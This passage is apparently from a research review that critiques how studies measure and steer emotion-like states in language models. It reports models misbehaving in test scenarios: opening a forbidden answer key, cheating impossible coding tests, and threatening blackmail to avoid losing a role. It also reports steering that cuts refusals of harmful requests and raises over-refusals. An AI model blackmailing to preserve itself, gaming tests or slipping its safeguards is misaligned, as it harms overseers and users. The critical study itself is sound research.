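| Ordinary requests | 4 | 4.58 | 0.33 | Judged frustration, frustration probe, welfare axis |
| Dismissive opponent | 7 | 3.17 | 1.00 | Negative feelings on a questionnaire |
| User in crisis | 0 | 0.58 | 0.00 | Desperation probe |

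All the measurements moved towards distress, as expected of an induced state, but they peaked in different settings. If one state drove them all, and each measurement rose in proportion to it, they would all peak in the same setting. Jhaveri and colleagues think the results fit a family of related states better than a single one.

On the puzzles, the judge found a lot of frustration in the replies, but the frustration probe didn't rise significantly. In the crisis, the replies showed almost no frustration, but the desperation probe rose more than in any other setting. The crisis is the only setting in which the user describes their own distress, so that probe may be responding to the user's situation or vocabulary.

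After the last rejection, the experimenters asked an unrelated question about a refrigerator. Judged frustration fell almost to zero, but questionnaire scores for negative feelings were still raised. The questionnaire items are about feelings, and the model answers them with the whole history still in the context, whereas a question about a refrigerator gives the model little reason to mention feelings. The questionnaire is therefore a poor test of whether a state has lasted.

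### The model's own words

Even when the prompt contains no emotional words, the model may add some to the context itself. These words can then prime later measurements and make them agree, as with the opening "I'm so sorry" in the bereavement example.

A simple example shows how this can look like growing distress. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of writing an emotional reply if its previous reply was calm, and a 90 percent chance if its previous reply was emotional. The share of emotional replies on each turn is then

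share = 0.1 + 0.8 × share on the previous turn

The share rises from 10 percent on the first turn to 18 percent on the second and 42 percent on the eighth, entirely because the model reads its own earlier words. If it couldn't see its earlier replies, the share would stay at 10 percent. A rising curve such as Gemma's is therefore not evidence on its own that something inside the model is building up.

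Soligo and colleagues replaced all of the model's earlier replies with the note "Previous response omitted" but kept the user's rejections. By the fifth turn, about 14 percent of replies to the puzzles scored 5 or higher, compared with about 80 percent when the earlier replies were left in. The average score still rose from 1.7 to 3.4. So the model's own earlier text accounts for most of the extreme replies, but repeated rejection has some effect without it.

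But the missing replies contained the failed calculations as well as emotional words, and a model that can't see seven failed attempts has less reason to conclude that the task is hopeless. A narrower edit would keep the arithmetic and delete only phrases like "I am so frustrated". Soligo and colleagues don't report this version, and this edit also wouldn't stop a word early in a reply from affecting the rest of that reply.

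The same study found that a model that almost never becomes distressed by itself will often continue distressed text it is given. The researchers trained Gemma to prefer the calm reply in 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies to the same puzzles, which cut the share of highly frustrated responses from 35 percent to 0.3 percent. They then gave the retrained model extremely distressed replies, reworded and with the last 200 tokens removed, and let it continue them. In 38 percent of cases the continuation scored 5 or higher.

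Putting the whole conversation into one user message, with the model's earlier replies quoted as plain text, made little difference. By the eighth turn, 77 percent of the replies to puzzles scored 5 or higher. So the effect doesn't depend on the chat format marking those replies as the model's own turns.

Another remedy is to have models continue text that stops before the first emotional word. Soligo and colleagues had Claude find that word in 20 highly frustrated Gemma replies. They cut the replies to puzzles off after 20 tokens, while the wording was still neutral, and had Claude reword these openings so that other models wouldn't have to continue text in Gemma's unfamiliar style. Each of six models then wrote 50 continuations. The instruct version of Gemma became highly frustrated in 6 percent of its continuations, compared with 2 percent for its base version and none for the instruct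 versions of Qwen and OLMo. Gemma can evidently become distressed without an emotional start, but only occasionally.

They didn't try this early cut on ordinary requests, because those produced very little emotion. They again measured the wording of the continuation. To test for a shared state, it would be more useful to read the activations at the cut, before the model has written any emotional word, and to ask the coin-flip question at the same point in a separate copy of the conversation.

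The questionnaire studies avoid the problem more simply. Coda-Forno and colleagues allowed the model only one token per answer, and Ben-Zion and colleagues sent each item separately, so no answer could influence the next. Their weakness is the emotional vocabulary in the prompt. In the rejection experiments, the user's messages contain almost no emotional words, but the model's replies are full of them, which is also a weakness.

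### Rule-breaking after rejection

A model's actions are harder to prime than its wording. Jhaveri and colleagues gave Gemma up to seven rejections, or the same number of neutral replies, and then an opportunity to break a rule. It could claim to have solved an impossible puzzle, use a tool to open a forbidden answer key, agree with a false statement or give up. They wrote 72 scenarios and ran each three times.

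Gemma misbehaved in 49 percent of runs after seven neutral replies and in 65 percent after seven rejections. Almost all of the increase came from opening the answer key, which rose by 38 percentage points. In one run, Gemma wrote that it had "exhausted all logical approaches" and then said it would read the file.

Opening a file has no emotional tone, and the user's messages contained no emotional words that could have led to it. But the model's own replies could have, since a model that has just written that it is desperate may go on to do what desperate characters do in stories. Seven rejections also give the model good reason to think, as a calm person could, that it can't solve the puzzle by itself. That makes the answer key more useful to it than it would be after seven messages saying "Okay".

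One more condition would help to separate these explanations. The user would reply neutrally throughout and then say once, just before the model could open the answer key, that all seven answers were wrong. The model would have the same information about its performance without the repeated rejection. If it opened the answer key just as often, that information would be enough to explain the behaviour.

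The probes add some evidence that the model's internal state plays a role. Jhaveri and colleagues took frustration and desperation readings on the reply just before each opportunity to misbehave. A reading one standard deviation higher was associated with about 31 percent higher odds of misbehaviour, even after adjusting for the number of rejections. The judge's rating of how frustrated the reply sounded didn't predict misbehaviour, so the readings contain information about what the model will do that its visible tone doesn't.

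A correlation like this would support a shared state if the wording were fixed, but the replies varied from run to run, and a probe may pick up words such as "exhausted" and "remaining option" that suggest a change of plan more than an emotion. Jhaveri and colleagues also added some of the controls in this analysis after starting it, and didn't adjust for turn position in the conversations with neutral replies.

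Another test controlled more directly for the model's own words. It compared Gemma with several versions of it, each trained further on different material, such as Gemma's own correct solutions to school mathematics problems, retold in a neutral or calm tone. All the models received the same seven-rejection histories, which the original Gemma had written. The further-trained versions had lower frustration and desperation readings on the next reply and broke fewer rules. Training on neutral retellings lowered the rate of misbehaviour from 65 to 48 percent.

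The histories were identical token for token, so the difference must come from the models themselves and not from calmer wording in the earlier turns. But because the test compares one model with another, it doesn't show how much of the original Gemma's rule-breaking came from the rejections and how much from its own frustrated replies. The further-trained versions also behaved better after neutral histories. The extra misbehaviour that followed rejection decreased in only two of them, and both became worse at correcting errors.

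Varying the user's feedback and the model's earlier replies independently would show how much each contributes to the rule-breaking. The experimenter would write a calm and a frustrated version of the same failed attempts, then follow each version with either rejections or neutral messages. Suppose Gemma opened the answer key in 60 percent of runs with rejections and frustrated replies, 55 percent with rejections and calm replies, 25 percent with neutral messages and frustrated replies, and 20 percent with neutral messages and calm replies. The feedback would account for 35 percentage points and the model's own wording for only 5. If the two effects were reversed, most of the rule-breaking would be the model's response to what it had written.

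Jhaveri and colleagues also had the model repair mistakes in worked arithmetic, a task unrelated to the rejections. Gemma did no worse after rejection. This is the closest test in their study to the coin flip, and the result suggests that rejection most clearly affects Gemma's decisions about the task that went badly.

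## Changing the activations directly

Steering leaves the prompt unchanged, so if a steered model prefers the sure 50 dollars more strongly than an unsteered one, the prompt's words can't explain the difference.

Steering also removes one of the three measurements from the evidence. If the experimenter adds the sadness direction v at strength β to an activation h, the activation reading at that layer becomes

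(h + βv) · v / |v| = h · v / |v| + β|v|

The reading rises by β|v| regardless of what the model does next, so only the tone of the reply and the choice can provide new evidence.

Changes in tone are weaker evidence than changes in choices and conduct, because a steering direction that only made gloomy words more likely would also produce gloomy text. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) had 190 people rate text from a steered variant of Llama 3. Moderate steering reliably strengthened the intended emotion, as readers perceived it, without making the text hard to follow. The effect was largest for disgust and fear and very small for surprise.

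### Preferences between activities

Sofroniew and colleagues offered Claude pairs of activities from a set of 64 that ranged from explaining science in simple terms to helping someone commit fraud. From the 4,032 choices, they computed an Elo rating for each activity. Elo ratings are also used to rank chess players, and they rise more for a win against a highly rated opponent. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, putting data into tables scored 1374, and defrauding elderly people of their savings scored 583.

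They then asked the model how it would feel about each activity and took emotion readings on the words that name the activity. The "blissful" reading correlated with the Elo rating at 0.71 and the "hostile" reading at −0.74.

Lexical priming could easily produce these correlations. Words like "defraud" and "stalk" are associated with hostility in ordinary writing, and a model trained to refuse requests containing them will rank those requests last regardless of its hostility reading. The correlations were about the same at every depth of the model, whereas steering changed preferences strongly only in the middle layers. A reading can therefore correlate with a preference at a layer where the reading has little influence on that preference.

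Sofroniew and colleagues tested steering by splitting the activities into two equal groups. They added an emotion direction to the tokens of the activities in one group, left the other unchanged, and reran all the pairs. The "blissful" direction raised the steered activities' ratings by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" direction lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half of its pairings would win about 77 percent after a gain of 212 and about 15 percent after a loss of 303.

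They repeated this with 35 directions. The more strongly a direction's reading had correlated with preference in the unsteered model, the more steering with it shifted preferences (r = 0.85). This is good evidence that the shifts aren't just damage from adding a large vector, because damage wouldn't follow the order that the unsteered readings predicted. But the 35 directions aren't independent tests, because how strongly each one's reading correlated with preference depended largely on how pleasant the emotion is (r = 0.76). The result may mostly show that pleasantness affects preference.

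Having the model answer with the letter A or B rules out one kind of word effect, because a direction that only made happy words more likely in the output couldn't shift the choice between those letters.

However, steering may act like rewording the option. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model describe activities while they steered the words naming those activities. At a strength of 0.3, meaning 0.3 times the average length of the activations at that layer, the model called defrauding elderly people "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, the strength used in the preference test, it no longer mentioned fraud and described making someone's day brighter. Some of the 212 points may therefore come from the model misidentifying the activity it was choosing.

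This experiment changed the options, whereas a mood is a state of whoever is choosing. In the bereavement example, the equivalent would be adding "blissful" to the words "a sure 50 dollars". To imitate a mood, an experimenter would add the sadness direction only to the tokens before the two options.

### Misconduct in test scenarios

Sofroniew and colleagues also steered the model in situations that could lead it to misbehave. In one, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It reads that it will soon lose its role or powers, and it learns an embarrassing secret about the executive responsible. In some runs it threatens to reveal the secret. The researchers ran this test on an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version was too aware of being tested to make the threat.

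The experiment used six versions of the scenario, each run 50 times. The versions that led to more blackmail had higher "desperate" readings and lower "calm" readings. The 50 runs of a version share one prompt, so there are only six prompt readings. With six points, a correlation must exceed 0.81 to pass the usual 5 percent significance test. The versions also differ in wording, and a pleading email raises the "desperate" reading by itself. Readings from the replies partly reflect the model's own words.

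Steering is a stronger test because it keeps the prompt fixed. In one scenario, the unsteered model used blackmail in 22 percent of runs. Adding the "desperate" direction at a strength of 0.05 raised this to 72 percent, and subtracting the "calm" direction raised it to 66 percent. Subtracting "desperate" or adding "calm" reduced it to zero. This strength is a tenth of the one used in the preference experiment, so confusion is a less likely explanation.

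Adding either the "happy" or the "sad" direction lowered the blackmail rate, so pleasantness alone doesn't explain the effects. Many directions might lower the rate just by disturbing the model's planning, so to interpret the fall to zero, we would need to know what a random direction of the same length does. The rise to 72 percent is harder to explain as a general disturbance.

In these runs, the model's emotional wording changed along with its behavior. With the "desperate" direction added, its written reasoning became frantic, and in one run it concluded that a threat was its only chance to survive. This wording could have led it to make the threat, just as Gemma's distressed replies may have contributed to its later rule-breaking.

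The programming experiments separate wording from conduct better. The researchers gave the model seven tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. As they raised the steering strength along the "desperate" direction from −0.1 to +0.1, the cheating rate rose from about 5 to about 70 percent. Raising the strength along the "calm" direction over the same range reduced the rate from about 65 to about 10 percent.

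One task asked for a function that adds up a list of numbers faster than the programming language allows. The test lists followed regular patterns, so the model could cheat with a formula that works only for such lists. It cheated in 30 percent of unsteered runs and in every run with "desperate" at +0.05 or "calm" at −0.05. Subtracting "calm" also produced capital letters and outbursts in the text. The example that Sofroniew and colleagues print with "desperate" added has no visible signs of emotion. In it, the model notes that most of the test lists are regular and writes the formula.

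So steering can change conduct without emotional wording in the text. This is the study's best evidence against the idea that the model's own emotional words cause the misconduct. But it is only an example, and visible signs of emotion generally increased with steering strength. A count of the emotional words in every steered run, along with how often the model cheated in runs that had none, would be more convincing. Steering could also begin at the failed test in an unsteered transcript, so that all the earlier text is identical.

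The direction itself could still carry something other than desperation, because people in stories like its source texts often take drastic steps. Sofroniew and colleagues checked for leftover story content by asking the steered model "What just happened?" The model replied that the conversation had only just begun and didn't recount any events from the stories. This suggests that the direction doesn't carry specific plots, but it could still carry a general association between having no options left and breaking rules.

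Their third test scored the model's replies to users with implausible beliefs, such as a painter who thinks his pictures predict disasters. Adding the "loving" direction made the model endorse the belief. Word effects could explain this result much more easily, because loving and agreeing replies use similar words.

### The words that begin a refusal

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, propose that steering along emotional dimensions works by changing how likely the model is to produce particular words. They call this lexical mediation. It resembles lexical priming, but it takes place in the output instead of the prompt, so it can occur even when the prompt has no emotional words.

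They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They built a difference-of-means direction for each of 27 emotions from the Reddit comments in GoEmotions, with neutral comments as the comparison. They asked the model to rate the 27 emotion names for valence and arousal, then combined the main axes of variation among the emotion directions into one axis that best reproduced the valence ratings and another that best reproduced the arousal ratings.

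As a check, they scored 44,728 English words on both axes and compared the scores with human ratings. The correlation was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal.

Arousal nevertheless had the clearer effect on behaviour. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, raising arousal to the highest level tested reduced refusals from 87 to about 5 percent. On XSTest, which measures overcautious refusals, lowering arousal increased refusals from 8 to 86 percent. The effects of valence were weaker and less regular.

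For comparison, nine random directions changed refusal by no more than 2 or 3 percentage points. This rules out the explanation that any disturbance of this size changes refusal, but it doesn't show that emotion is responsible. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so a random direction barely overlaps with any direction the model uses. A direction for formal prose might also have a larger effect than a random one.

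Three of the nine control directions lay in the plane of the valence and arousal axes, so they were mixtures of two axes that each change refusal. Yet they, like the other six, had no effect on refusal. The two effects could cancel in one mixture, but it would be surprising if they cancelled in all three.

The argument for lexical mediation begins with the formulaic wording of refusals. In Llama, 77.1 percent of refusals contained the opening "I can't", and no compliant answer did. Compliant answers often began with "Here" or "Yes". The model computes word probabilities from the dot product of its last activation with a vector for each word. The vectors for refusal words had an average valence of −0.011 and an average arousal of −0.007, while those for compliance words had an average valence of +0.012 and an average arousal of about 0. Moving the activation towards low arousal and negative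 valence should therefore make "I can't" more likely, and the rest of the refusal would follow from that opening.

The probabilities did shift as this predicts. Lowering arousal by 0.30 raised the log-odds of refusal words over compliance words by 5.20, and raising it by the same amount lowered them by 5.63. However, a model can refuse only by producing words, so the probability of "I can't" would also rise if steering made the model judge the request more dangerous. We would see this shift under almost any explanation of the refusals.

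The geometry also seems too weak to account for a shift of this size. Suppose that the arousal axis pointed the same way at all 32 layers and that each layer simply passed on what steering had added. The direct effect on the difference between the two groups of words would be about

32 × 0.30 × 0.007 ≈ 0.07

This figure is rough because the model rescales its activations before the last step, but it is far below 5. Most of the effect probably comes from later layers processing the steered activations. The published averages for the word groups also differ more in valence (0.023) than in arousal (0.007), although steering along arousal worked better. Sun and colleagues report an angle of 256 degrees for the difference between the groups, which would be mostly arousal, but their averages give about 197 degrees, which is mostly valence.

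In their most direct test, they froze the scores of 21 refusal and compliance words during generation so that steering couldn't change them. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the model refused.

| Words with frozen scores | No steering | Arousal lowered by 0.10 | Rise from steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5 | 90.0 | 3.5 |
| 21 refusal and compliance words | 26.0 | 44.0 | 18.0 |
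| 21 random words | 86.5 | 90.0 | 3.5 |

Sun and colleagues take the fall from 90.0 to 44.0 as confirmation that these words are part of refusal. That seems right, but refusals also collapsed when the scores were frozen without steering, so the freeze evidently disrupted refusals by itself. It would have changed nothing if the frozen scores had been the model's own unsteered scores at each point in the reply.

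The last column is more relevant to steering. With the scores of the 21 words frozen, steering still raised refusals by 18 points, so some of its effect must come from something else, such as other words or the model's assessment of the request. Without the freeze, refusals were already so common that they had little room to rise.

Results for individual emotions are also hard to reconcile with this account. Joy and excitement are pleasant and high in arousal, so steering towards them should reduce refusals. At a strength of 0.30, joy instead raised refusals on HarmBench from 86.5 to 95.5 percent, and excitement to 93.8 percent. Anger, disgust, fear and sadness raised them too. All six directions come from subtracting the same neutral comments, so they share whatever distinguishes emotional Reddit comments from neutral ones, which may be style or vocabulary. The researchers centred the directions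 before finding the valence and arousal axes, which removed most of this shared part from the axes.

The effect was weaker in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. They refused about 89.5 percent of the harmful requests without steering and 67 percent at a strength of +3, which is nearly seven times the highest strength used on Llama. At +3, 17 percent of Qwen3-8B's outputs were abnormal.

Sun and colleagues also put emotional sentences, such as "Your friend Bob is dead", before 750 requests. All 15 sentences moved the activations towards negative valence and lower arousal, and the sentence with the largest shift raised refusals by 30 points. But the sentences include news of a house fire and a missing sister, which is unlikely to lower a person's arousal. Together with the correlation of 0.23, this suggests that the arousal axis may represent something other than arousal.

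They don't claim that lexical mediation is the only mechanism. It is most plausible for behaviours that begin with stock phrases, as refusals do. It explains much less about a choice between the letters A and B, or about a program that cheats its tests but contains no emotional words.

### Writing about gratitude and injecting it

Fan compared steering with the emotional writing task it was meant to replace. The Llama model answered as each of 100 personas, based on profiles of real survey participants. Besides the gratitude task, Fan also used a version about control, in which the persona recalled an incident where they either had no control or were in control.

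Each persona went through eight conditions in each version. Two included the writing task. The other six went straight to the questions, with the direction added at one of four strengths, the opposite direction added at one strength, or nothing added. The condition with nothing added, the no-injection baseline, separates the effect of the direction from the effect of leaving out the writing.

A closely related measure followed the ratings of gratitude or control. It was feeling moved and uplifted in one version and fatigue in the other. The more distantly related measures were concern for people hurt by tariffs and a desire for predictability. All scores in the table are averages on a seven-point scale.

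| Condition | Gratitude | Uplift | Concern | Sense of control | Fatigue | Desire for predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, emotional task | 4.85 | 3.70 | 6.51 | 3.90 | 2.64 | 5.50 |
| Writing, comparison task | 3.75 | 3.12 | 6.49 | 4.53 | 2.21 | 5.38 |
| No writing, no injection | 3.85 | 3.51 | 6.07 | 4.25 | 2.65 | 5.29 |
| Injection, 1.8 | 3.97 | 3.73 | 6.33 | 3.14 | 3.59 | 5.28 |
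| Injection, 2.5 | 4.55 | 4.48 | 6.25 | 2.92 | 3.73 | 5.22 |
| Injection, 3.2 | 5.72 | 5.55 | 6.61 | 2.86 | 4.06 | 5.20 |
| Injection, 3.9 | 6.19 | 6.01 | 6.56 | 2.39 | 4.49 | 4.75 |
| Opposite direction, 2.5 | 3.75 | 3.62 | 5.89 | 4.79 | 2.55 | 4.73 |

On the gratitude ratings, injection matched the effect of the writing task at a strength of about 2.7 and exceeded it at higher strengths. In the control version, injection had a larger effect than the writing task even at the lowest strength.

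In the no-injection baseline, leaving out the writing task raised fatigue from 2.21 to 2.65, almost exactly the level after writing about a loss of control. It also lowered concern about tariffs by 0.42 points, while the gratitude task had changed it by only 0.02. An experimenter who compared injection only with the writing conditions would have attributed some of these changes to the injected direction.

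The fatigue results are also strange because several of the questions ask how it felt to recall and describe the event, but in the injection conditions the model hadn't recalled any event. Injection at 1.8 still raised fatigue from 2.65 to 3.59. The direction may simply have made the model agree more with unpleasant statements.

The gratitude results also allow the ratio test from the crossed design. If one state drove both gratitude and uplift, writing and injection should raise the two in the same ratio. Writing raised gratitude by 1.10 and uplift by 0.58, so gratitude rose almost twice as much. Compared with no injection, injection at 2.5 raised gratitude by 0.70 and uplift by 0.97, and uplift rose more than gratitude at every strength. The writing conditions differ in other ways, but these figures aren't evidence that injection recreated the state that writing induces. Fan interprets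 the results as injection amplifying the model's existing tendency to overreact.

The scores for desire for predictability are a reason for caution about the distant outcomes. Adding the in-control direction lowered the score from 5.29 to 4.73, and adding the lack-of-control direction at the highest strength lowered it to 4.75. If the direction represented only control, the two changes should have had opposite effects. A general disturbance would lower the score in both cases, although only 77 percent of the answers at the highest strength were usable.

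The directions that Fan built mix emotion with topic and instruction wording, which allows for several explanations. If the instruction makes up a share f of the tokens in the averages, then roughly

v = f × (difference between the instructions) + (1 − f) × (difference between the pieces of writing)

The instruction is the same in every example of a condition, so its contribution doesn't average out with more examples. The participants' writing also differs in vocabulary. A simple classifier using only word counts separated the gratitude pieces from the morning routines perfectly, and the two control tasks with 77 percent accuracy. Fan thinks the results fit directions that track topic and wording at least as much as emotion.

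### Directions that could serve as controls

A direction extracted from confounded texts may carry the confound with it. Suppose the sadness direction is a sum of three parts, v = s + t + w, where s comes from the emotional situation, t from the topic and w from the vocabulary. For small strengths, the shift in the model's choice is approximately

shift = β × (g · s + g · t + g · w)

where g describes how sensitive the choice is to small changes in the activation. If g · s is zero and g · w is not, steering with the "sadness" direction will still move the choice. The prompt contains no sad words, but the experimenter has added their effect to the activations.

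Steering separately with directions that lack the emotional situation would show how much the other parts contribute. The table gives these controls for the bereavement example.

| Control direction | How to build it | What a similar effect on the choice would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Random numbers, scaled to the length of the sadness direction | Any disturbance of this size shifts the choice |
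| Topic-only | Unemotional texts about the funeral trade minus unemotional texts about garages | Talk of death and its costs is enough |
| Vocabulary-only | Sad words in scrambled lists or record titles, minus neutral words in the same format | Sad words are enough, without a sad event |

Sun and colleagues used random directions as controls. Fan used a no-injection baseline and the opposite direction, but no random direction. Neither study steered with a topic-only or vocabulary-only direction. Sofroniew and colleagues compared 35 emotion directions and found that different emotions have different effects, but each emotion also has its own vocabulary.

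Suppose the sadness direction makes the model choose the sure 50 dollars 20 percentage points more often, while the increase is 1 point for a random direction, 4 points for the topic-only direction and 17 points for the vocabulary-only direction. Most of the effect could then come from sad words. If the vocabulary-only direction produced an increase of only 2 points, lexical priming would be a poor explanation. The control directions should also disturb the model about equally, and giving them equal length doesn't guarantee this. One way to match them is to choose strengths that lower the model's accuracy on neutral questions by the same amount.

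Subtracting the vocabulary-only direction from the sadness direction and steering with the remainder would leave some confounding. A better approach is to build the sadness direction from texts with equal vocabulary, such as the two messages about the mother and the car, which use the same words in a different order. Across many such pairs, the contributions of single words would largely cancel, leaving mainly what depends on word order. If steering with that direction still moved the model towards the sure 50 dollars, sad vocabulary would be an unlikely cause, though the direction could still encode the idea that funerals are expensive.
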